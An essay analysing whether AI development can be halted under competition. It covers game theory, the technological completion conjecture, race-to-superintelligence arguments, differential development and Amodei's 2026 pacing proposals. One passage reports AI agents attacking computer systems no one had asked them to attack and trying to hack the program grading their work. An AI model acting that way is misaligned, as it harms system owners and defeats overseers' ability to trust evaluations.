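# Can Technological Development Be Halted Under Competition, and What Follows If It Cannot?

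## The argument that the genie cannot be put back

People have long argued about whether a society can decide not to have a technology. Many conclude that it cannot if several states or firms could each build it. They reason that whoever stops will fall behind those who continue, so the technology will arrive anyway, and the sensible course is to make its arrival go as well as possible. People usually express this by saying that the genie cannot be put back in the bottle. Technologists argued over this reasoning in 2000 in relation to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and in 2026 it recurs throughout the dispute over advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

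In September 2026 Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Within a day leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that the pace was too high. Their call was for a slowdown rather than a stop. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributed this preference to a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that someone will sooner or later invent any technology that is possible. Martin wrote that anyone who accepts this will find an indefinite stop impractical.

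### The argument, step by step

Laid out in full, the reasoning has four premises and two conclusions.

1. The technology is possible, and it is valuable to whoever has it.
2. Several rivals can build it.
3. Each rival gains by continuing, whatever the others do.
4. Nobody can bind them all to stop.
5. Therefore somebody will build it.
6. Therefore we should choose the best outcome among those that remain.

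Most of the pressure to keep developing technology comes from rivalry. *The Future of Humanity*, a short essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how this worked historically. When one country or culture adopted policies that stopped growth, development continued elsewhere until others could invade it or force it to reform. Bostrom also names the exception, a "singleton", meaning a world order with only one independent agent at the top. With no outside competitor, a singleton could stop development without being overtaken. The argument depends on premises 2 and 4.

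The "therefore" in step 5 introduces a forecast about what rivals will do, while the one in step 6 introduces advice. Someone can accept the forecast and reject the advice. They might be certain that the technology will come one day and still think a thirty-year delay is worth fighting for. They might also believe that helping to build it is wrong, regardless of who else does, or suspect that joining in to shape the technology mostly makes it arrive sooner.

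People often make both inferences together. In a passage that The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) reproduces, the inventor Ray Kurzweil says that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics "cannot be stopped", and that trying to give them up would only distract from the vital task of developing standards and defences. He writes, "This is a race, and there is no alternative." But people can want to shape a technology without believing that it is unstoppable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei, says that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and wants regulation because it changes what markets reward.

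### What "stopping" could mean

The genie metaphor fits some kinds of restraint much better than others, and it fits best when the aim is to un-invent something people already know how to make. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), a longer paper with the same title as the short essay, treats technology as information that people can pass on, so a farmer's tractor is an artefact and the technology is the knowledge needed to produce tractors. Un-inventing the tractor would therefore mean erasing that knowledge everywhere, which hardly anyone proposes for any technology.

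The argument does not apply to technology that nobody has invented yet. Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, is one example. Many people have ideas about how to build it, but nobody has a complete method that others would need to forget. A society can also build a technology, or learn how to, and then leave it unused. Bostrom states that obtaining a capability does not imply using it in a particular way, "or even that it will be used at all". So even if we proved that nobody can erase knowledge of AI, we would have learned little about whether rivals could refrain from training or releasing a more capable system.

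Proposals also vary in how much restraint they involve and for how long. In a halt, all capable actors stop developing a technology and set no date for resuming. A pause also stops development, but is meant to end on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Pacing slows development without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei asked for pacing in September 2026: "Progress will still seem fast". An argument that a halt would never last does not count against a six-month pause, and may not count against pacing. But Premise 3 applies to all three to some degree. A firm that slows down still gives up part of its lead, which is why Martin doubts that the laboratories will even slow down on their own.

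The argument's strength depends most on who holds back. Restraint is unilateral when one actor practises it whatever the others do, and universal when every actor able to build the technology practises it. The six steps are strongest against a unilateral halt, because rivals carry on. The objection that others will overtake does not apply while a universal halt holds, so the argument then depends on premise 4, which concerns whether anyone could bring every capable actor in and keep them there. In much of the dispute over "stopping", one side attacks unilateral restraint while the other defends universal restraint.

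### Why each rival continues

Premise 3 describes a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or continue. The payoffs below are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
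| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by continuing. Continuing is better for A in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both continue and get 2 each, though each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by breaking away. The outcomes in which only one side holds back are not equilibria either, because that side can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by continuing. Mutual continuing is the only equilibrium, because a side that stops alone drops from 2 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains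 that any payoffs in the same order produce this result, and that each player needs to know only its own payoffs. The trap therefore does not depend on malice or on a mistake about the other side's intentions.

The game assumes premise 4, because its players cannot make binding agreements. Suppose an enforcer could take 2 points from anyone who continued. If its rival held back, a player would then get 2 points for continuing and 3 for holding back. If its rival continued, it would get 0 for continuing and 1 for holding back. Restraint would be the better choice in both cases. Premises 3 and 4 are therefore not independent, because an authority able to bind the rivals would also change what each of them gains by continuing.

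It is much less certain that real competitors face these payoffs than that the arithmetic is correct. Martin reports that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to see their situation as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. In the table's game, that assurance would not change a firm's choice, because a firm certain of its rival's restraint still does better by continuing, 4 against 3. Firms that would slow down if they had the assurance are instead in a trust dilemma, where restraint is the best reply to restraint. Which game they face depends on whether continuing while a rival holds back really is better for a firm than mutual restraint, and a developer who expected to lose control of the finished technology would have reason to doubt that.

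Competitors in a race also rarely choose just once. When Flood and Dresher had colleagues play the game a hundred times, the players did not settle into always defecting. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that this left open what would be rational in a single round. That is fair, but laboratories that release new models every few months are in a situation closer to the repeated game than to a single round.

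### The technological completion conjecture

A broader belief often lies behind premise 1 and step 5, that people will build whatever they can build. Its most careful statement is the technological completion conjecture, from Bostrom's longer 2009 paper. The conjecture is that if work on science and technology does not "effectively cease", people will gain every important basic capability that a possible technology could give them. By "possible" Bostrom means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

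Bostrom compares research effort to sand pouring into a large box, which represents the space of obtainable capabilities. Where the sand is poured determines which piles rise first, but if the pouring continues, the whole box fills. Even if everyone neglects a line of research, researchers eventually reach its result, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

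Read literally, the "if" clause in Bostrom's conjecture concerns science and engineering as a whole. If every AI laboratory closed while chip design and neuroscience went on, efforts would not have ceased in Bostrom's sense, and the conjecture would imply that advanced AI comes anyway. A supporter of a halt has two answers, and Bostrom's own text allows for both. One is to accept the conjecture but hold that development efforts will at some point effectively cease. The other is to reject the conjecture because some possible technology will never be developed even though research continues elsewhere. A lasting halt on one technology would be such a case. Whether rivals can keep up a halt of that sort is the point in dispute, so anyone who cites the conjecture to support step 5 has assumed the answer.

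In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds the conjecture broadly plausible and sees its danger as a reason to try to stop it from coming true through coordinated action. He is not hopeful about this because he found no past ban that was watertight, but he still treats the conjecture as something people might make false.

The technological completion conjecture also sets no date, so a halt on AI that lasted two hundred years and then collapsed would be consistent with it. Bostrom's formal sentence does not contain the word "eventually", but his explanation around it does, and paraphrases such as the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* include the word in the definition. The wait can be very long. Charles Babbage envisioned a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s, and most of it was not built until 1991, although Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's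 day could probably have made the parts.

Someone can believe that powerful AI is inevitable and still call for slowing it down. In January 2026, Amodei described humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and in September he asked for a slower passage. Even if certain technologies are inevitable, people may still be able to influence when and in what order they arrive. The order matters a good deal where one technology protects against another.

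### Joy's case for relinquishment

The modern debate dates from April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up development of the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He wanted this applied to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics.

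Joy had raised the central worry in a talk the previous October. In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), Joy observed that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons often needed large installations or rare expertise, whereas the new technologies would be small, portable and within the reach of small groups. Salon's interview *Killjoy* (2000) adds further differences: self-replicating products let one person do enormous harm and cannot be recalled after release, and the work is commercial, so it spreads loosely and makes a great deal of money.

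Each of these reasons to want restraint also makes it harder, as Joy recognized. He thought it would be difficult but "not inconceivable" to manage many companies with disastrous technology in their laboratories, but inconceivable to manage every person on Earth. By that standard, the contest among a handful of capable states and firms is the easier problem.

Joy also responded directly to the six-step argument. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he described the view that "there's nothing we can do about it", so society should spend more on the technologies and look for solutions to the problems each creates. Joy called this view superficially attractive because it leaves the free pursuit of innovation untouched, but he thought it ignored the advantage of attack over defence, because a defender against engineered viruses has to stop every one. He had no answer to premise 4, and conceded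 that the institutions for a collective choice did not exist and that action was a very long way off.

His critics focused on that gap. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, argued that in a competitive environment giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations", and that broad bans would drive the work underground, leaving deadly expertise to the least responsible. But he accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate themselves in the natural environment. This concession is larger than it looks, because if developers can give up one dangerous design, competition does not force them to build everything they can. The disagreement is then about how much a competitor loses by abstaining.

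In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More put the chance of global relinquishment at practically zero. He argued that six billion people would not agree to give up such benefits and military power, and that the world had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons even though they are relatively easy to detect. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none because it would disarm the responsible and leave everyone else armed, and he concluded that open societies should speed up.

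Other critics doubted Joy's picture of the danger. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, objected that people cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars were a good thing, so they can hardly pick out in advance which inventions to forgo. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused both enthusiasts and pessimists of tunnel vision. Forecasters in the 1950s had promised a small nuclear power plant in every home, but they had not considered the protesters, regulators, worried neighbours of failed reactors and treaties against proliferation that then slowed the industry "to a crawl". Part of this reply relied on the weakness of machines, which could barely learn in 2000, and is now out of date. The point about forecasting still applies to step 5, which is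 a prediction about people, because they may react to the prediction itself.

### Three positions

The AI debate of 2026 divides along similar lines, and some want to stay ahead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that there could be no moratorium on AI development without losing the competitive edge to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, cites a Reuters report for his remarks. People who take this view accept the forecast in step 5 and think the best outcome still possible is for their own side to get there first. The Chinese experts in Qi's article saw the same aim behind Amodei's call to slow down.

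Others want to shape the technology's course by pacing it or by changing what gets built and in what order. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices made by the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, so when there are many capable builders, how they build it matters enormously.

The remaining position is to seek a halt, which requires rejecting premise 4. In 2000, Joy hoped that humanity might simply agree to one. Anyone who wants a halt today has to say whether the capable states would bind themselves by treaty or some of them would compel the rest.

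## The case for staying ahead

Even if a country acting alone cannot stop the most powerful AI systems from being built, it can still influence who builds them first. Advocates of staying ahead nearly always argue that the United States should stay ahead of China. The strongest version of their argument has three steps.

First, if one side pauses, another will still develop the technology and take the lead. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, argued this in opposing a bill to ban further advances in AI: "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does." If advanced AI is dangerous, a Chinese system endangers Americans too, so a country that pauses alone gives up its lead and may be no safer. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) cites a Cold War precedent, when the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons programmes and raced ahead.

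Second, a lead lets a state set terms. It can share or withhold the best systems, and it has more leverage when negotiating safety rules.

Third, a lead can later give a developer time to be careful. With a rival close behind, a developer has little time to test anything, but with a year's lead it can stop at the dangerous stage and work on safety. So someone who is quite afraid of AI may still want their own country to develop it quickly.

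A Chinese strategist who distrusts Washington could follow the same reasoning and conclude that China should hurry. An advocate who says it would be best for one particular side to win also has to show that this side would use its lead better. American advocates usually point to democracy, and fear that an authoritarian state would use the technology to dominate the world permanently.

Supporters of a universal halt can accept the first step, because it is an argument only against unilateral restraint. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a US-only ban on new data centres and calls for an international prohibition on superintelligence that would also bind China.

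### Who makes the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out all three steps in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake. One section is headed "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". For the third step, he wrote that the United States could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead for extra work on safety (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Washington could then oversee an international safety regime, he argued.

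The essay is now more than two years old. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's forecasts for specific dates and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Governments have not tightened security as Aschenbrenner expected, and Washington has loosened its export controls.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the American Enterprise Institute replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and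 more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's plans are good evidence that a rival intends to continue, but weaker evidence that it would soon take the lead. Brookings notes that the $53 billion covers three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

House Speaker Mike Johnson's September 2026 objection to an AI moratorium rests on the first step. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that he also rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, but expected the American and Chinese presidents to make commitments to each other and said that companies that wanted to slow down should do so. According to Qi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said that laboratories should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important.

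President Trump has been less consistent. In September he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). By November he sounded more open to rules. CBS asked him in an interview whether the country should accept AI's risks to keep its lead over China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He answered that the dangers were manageable, that he would work with Democrats on safeguards, and that he did not want regulation to leave the United States a distant second, according to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026). Ten days later he rejected global regulation of AI while President Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation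 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

These officials mostly rely on the first step. They talk about an edge over China, which is a looser aim than reaching superintelligence first. Mark Beall (2025) drew this distinction in testimony to a House committee, saying that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and one towards superintelligence. It is much less clear that China is in the second race. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that American companies seek AI that can improve itself and yield "runaway advantages", while China appears to be running a different race. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence.

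That evidence barely weakens the first step, because a rival developing at an ordinary pace will still overtake a country that has stopped. But it does count against speeding up, since a country can stay ahead of such a rival without racing.

### Is winning decisive?

The strongest reason to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is that the winner might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough for complete world domination. AGI is AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive task. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the view that a state should race to it: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets this advantage, and that some other actor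 is racing or probably will.

Without that second assumption, a race to AGI has no point at which someone has won. The leader would still get richer and stronger, but the others could resist together and might catch up, so falling behind would be much less frightening.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the assumption because progress may be gradual. Suppose we number AI systems by capability. Advocates of racing seem to imagine that, at some level, an AI can dominate any rival one level below. But dominance may require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15, and wide gaps are hard to open. Each advance at the frontier may cost more than the last, while followers can train their own systems on a leader's outputs. Military strength may also depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which even a highly capable system would need time to manufacture.

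A follower can also interfere with the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level would keep out a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations, and they put AI companies at level two or three. A state that steals a finished model closes much of the gap at once, if it has the skill to use the model. A follower could also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

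Advocates of racing can reasonably answer that there may be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, producing better systems that speed it up further. A lead of a few months could then become very large before rivals had time to copy or steal the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility, but reply that a decisive advantage belongs to whoever controls the systems, and that developers are most likely to lose control when development is this rapid. This seems to be a good reason to doubt that the leading state would end up dominant, but it doesn't reassure a state that expects its rival to take the risk.

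They then put their doubts into a payoff table like the prisoner's dilemma. At first a side gets 4 for racing while its rival holds back, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. The dangers of a hurried race lower the 2 to 1, and the doubts about dominance lower the 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but the table shows only that racing is no longer better in every case. If the rival holds back, a side now gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, a side gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. A side still never does worse by racing, so the case for restraint has to come from outside the table. They give two reasons for restraint: racing makes the rival more likely to race, and cooperation brings benefits of its own. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

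### A prize large enough to attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is why racing to build it is self-defeating.

They say the advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence arrived as a sudden leap, since rivals could match gradual improvement, and if it could overcome nuclear deterrence. But a nuclear-armed rival that believes both conditions will be met will see the project as a threat to its survival and have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The rival could also try to steal the technology, as Soviet spies did with the Manhattan Project. The leader would lose its lead if the theft worked, and the rival would have more reason to attack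 if it didn't.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this problem. The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing to build it, and the main motive for the American project would disappear. The leader might hide its progress, but that is difficult for a project that needs so much power, equipment and staff. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win. That requires a very close race, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety, so the third step fails.

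A leader that avoids war still has to control what it has built. If its systems improve fast enough to give it a decisive advantage, it will have little time to develop methods of control, and a system able to defeat the world's armies would be the worst one to lose control of. If the leader does keep control, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country. Katzke and Futerman think that a coup would become far more likely, and that even a controlled superintelligence might be incompatible with democratic checks. If they are right, the fact that a country is democratic before it wins is a poor reason to trust it afterward.

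### The reply

Advocates of racing can question how likely an attack is, and Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, give some reasons for doubt. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late, and a strike might not destroy the programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a rival would be more tempted to strike if it could see an intelligence explosion under way.

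A rival that does not take superintelligence seriously now might build it later. Katzke and Futerman are right that such a rival gives a state no reason to race today, but a state that stopped altogether would be relying on that rival never to change its mind.

The best reply compares risks, using numbers that Katzke and Futerman themselves provide. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build it, leading either to a loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A state that considers these two outcomes equally bad will build, because 10% is less than 20%.

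This result depends on how careful the rival is and on how much worse extinction is than being dominated. Suppose that any loss of control means extinction. If China would also lose control 10% of the time, holding back carries a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance, while building carries a 10% chance of extinction. Building would then mean accepting five times the risk of extinction to avoid being dominated. But if China would lose control half the time, holding back carries the same 10% chance of extinction as building, plus a 10% chance of dominance, so building is clearly better. The case for racing is therefore fairly weak against a careful rival and gets stronger the more reckless the rival is.

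The comparison also treats the percentages as fixed, although hurrying may raise the 10%. It leaves out the possibility of an agreement that would lower the 20%, which Katzke and Futerman favour.

Advocates could also drop the claim that winning is decisive. A year's lead might help a country negotiate and develop the technology more carefully even if it never brought dominance, and a rival would have less reason to go to war over it. This position is easier to defend, but it weakens the case for taking large risks to win, because the loser would also have less to fear. Brookings cites a similar point from former National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who argued that many decisions on export controls depend on how near one thinks superintelligence is.

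### Spending a lead on caution

How long a leader can pause for safety work depends on the size of its lead and the speed of its rival. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead, meaning that the rival's best system today matches what the leader had a year ago. The leader reaches a stage it considers dangerous, stops improving its systems and moves its researchers to safety work. A rival developing at the leader's old pace catches up after 12 months. A faster rival takes 12 months divided by its speed relative to that pace.

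| Rival's speed (leader's old pace = 1) | Months until the rival draws level | Months until the lead is down to 6 months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |

Followers may well move faster than leaders because they can copy methods already shown to work. Theft shortens a lead more abruptly. If a rival steals a model that the leader finished two months ago, and can use it, a 12-month lead shrinks to two months.

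The last column matters if the leader also wants to set terms. Every month it uses for caution shrinks the lead that gives it power over the rival. If dominance requires a wide gap, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest, a leader that wants to keep that gap may have almost no time for caution. The second and third steps of the argument therefore conflict, because both need the same months of lead.

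The leader could slow down instead of stopping. If it moved at half speed and put half its effort into safety, a rival as fast as the leader used to be would take 24 months to catch up. In that time the leader would do 12 months' worth of safety work, the same as if it had stopped completely. If the rival sped up to 1.5 times its old pace, it would catch up in 12 months, and the leader would do six months' worth of safety work, compared with eight if it had stopped.

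Staying ahead also requires building a lead, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that doing so makes development less safe. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them.

Advocates of racing can answer that the leader gets this time back at the end. Suppose the dangerous stage is 36 months away for the leader at its ordinary pace and 42 months away for the rival. If the leader doubles its speed, it gets there in 18 months. If the rival doesn't react, the leader can then wait 24 months before the rival arrives. The rival still arrives after 42 months, but the leader spends more of that time with advanced systems, which it can study and use for safety research. If the rival also doubles its speed, however, it arrives after 21 months. The lead shrinks to three months, and both sides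 reach the dangerous stage in half the time. Racing for the sake of safety therefore depends heavily on the rival not responding, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals are too determined to win to be persuaded to slow down.

Some safety measures need calendar time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that legislation, public debate and agreements between governments do not speed up when AI research does, so a few months at the end may be a poor substitute for years beforehand.

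Finally, someone has to decide to use the lead to pause for safety. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would make a safety regime an important goal, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. Johnson would leave the decision to the companies, but a company has to worry about its nearest competitor, which may well be American. If that competitor is one month behind and progressing equally fast, the leading company can pause for only a month before losing its place, even if the best Chinese laboratory is a year behind.

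## The case for shaping the technology instead of stopping it

A government or company that cannot stop a technology on its own may still be able to change how it arrives. It can speed up work on defences, slow the most dangerous lines of research and make developers test what they build. People who favour this approach worry more about the order in which technologies arrive and how carefully people build them than about which country builds them first.

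### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom named the idea "differential technological development" in 2002, in a paper about human extinction. He thought it was probably impossible, in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But people could affect how fast technologies arrived, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous (*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the full passage and comments on it). In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come early and biological weapons to come as late as possible.

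Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors restated the idea in 2022 as a principle for funders and regulators. They emphasized relative timing and listed three kinds of technology worth developing sooner. Safety technologies make a risky technology less risky, defensive technologies protect people from its effects, and substitutes offer similar benefits with less danger, as when low-emission energy replaces fossil fuels.

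Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a more defensive version in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for defence but also for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin mainly wants to speed up protection against threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks, and he prefers protection that doesn't require a central authority to decide who can be trusted with power. His version depends less on rivals slowing down.

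A made-up example shows why timing matters. Suppose somebody learns to make a dangerous engineered virus in year 10, and a vaccine against it arrives in year 14. Each year without the vaccine carries a 5% chance of an attack that kills ten million people, which is 500,000 expected deaths a year. Once the vaccine exists, attacks do no harm.

| Change | Virus arrives | Vaccine arrives | Undefended years | Expected deaths |
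|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 | 2 million |
| Both five years later | Year 15 | Year 19 | 4 | 2 million |
| Both three years sooner | Year 7 | Year 11 | 4 | 2 million |
| Virus two years later | Year 12 | Year 14 | 2 | 1 million |
| Vaccine two years sooner | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 1 million |
| Virus two years later, vaccine two years sooner | Year 12 | Year 12 | 0 | 0 |

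Slowing everything by five years only postpones the deaths. To reduce them, a slowdown must delay the virus more than the vaccine, which is difficult if the defence depends on studying the danger. If researchers can learn to make an advanced AI system safe only once they have the system, then delaying the system delays the safety work by the same amount.

The example assumes a perfect vaccine. If one attack in ten still succeeded, there would be 50,000 expected deaths in every year after the vaccine arrived, and delaying the virus would save lives even if the vaccine were delayed by the same amount of time.

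It also assumes that everyone knows which technology is dangerous. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks this is often unclear, and that well-informed people disagree about it for different reasons. A missile shield looks defensive, but it could make a country more willing to strike first because it has less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies that reduce risk included surveillance, which many people would call a tool of tyranny, and superintelligence. He argued then that we would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that getting it early would help with other threats, including nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would now count work on superintelligence as differential development, though he finds it at least plausible that we will need superintelligence to build adequate defences.

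### Amodei's argument for pacing

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei says that calls to pause or slow AI in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good answer to what developers would do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers use it for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

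This seems right about technical research but less convincing about politics. Legislatures and diplomats need years regardless of what the models can do, and a slowdown in 2023 would have given them some of that time.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the pace. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines.

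His plan has three steps, and each needs more parties than the last. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, a step Anthropic committed to take on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support for forms of agreement that are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

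In November, Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He then proposed five principles for American legislation, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, sets out in more detail:

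- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would wait for a set period before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
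- Companies could not train or deploy models past certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Under the fifth principle, a company that reached a threshold without adequate safety measures would have to pause development until it had them.

Amodei expects good practice to spread partly through competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to mention that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But he admits that this works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

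Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the trade is a bad one because Anthropic's example pulls rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better practice, and he considers even the best current practice woefully inadequate. He also objects that Amodei asserts more than argues that careful work can make the risks very small. If care can make AI safe, it matters enormously who is careful, but if nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, a careful developer mostly reaches the same danger a little later.

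### Do Amodei's three statements fit together?

On 6 December, six days after the second essay appeared, Amodei wrote about a pause again in a post quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He said that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that they should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China" if there were one. He thought the chances were "very low", particularly of keeping a pause in place for long, "but we should try".

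Amodei's three statements are consistent about what is likely. "Infeasible" is stronger than "very low", but in all three he puts most of his hope in a slowdown. The statements are harder to reconcile on whether a pause would be good. In November he called stopping or pausing undesirable without making any exception, but a week later he said the United States should join a global pause if it could get one.

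His own reasons probably explain the difference. The worry about authoritarian states mostly disappears if China pauses too. A short pause only delays the benefits of AI. Someone who believes people can build AI safely may still want them to have more time. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he thinks a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two. So in November he may have meant to reject only a unilateral or indefinite stop, though that isn't what he wrote.

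Amodei rejects a general unilateral pause, but his company, Anthropic, has taken a small one on part of its work. It postponed the first main stage of building its next model, pretraining, from November to January at the earliest, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei evidently thinks Anthropic can manage a pause of that size but not a general one.

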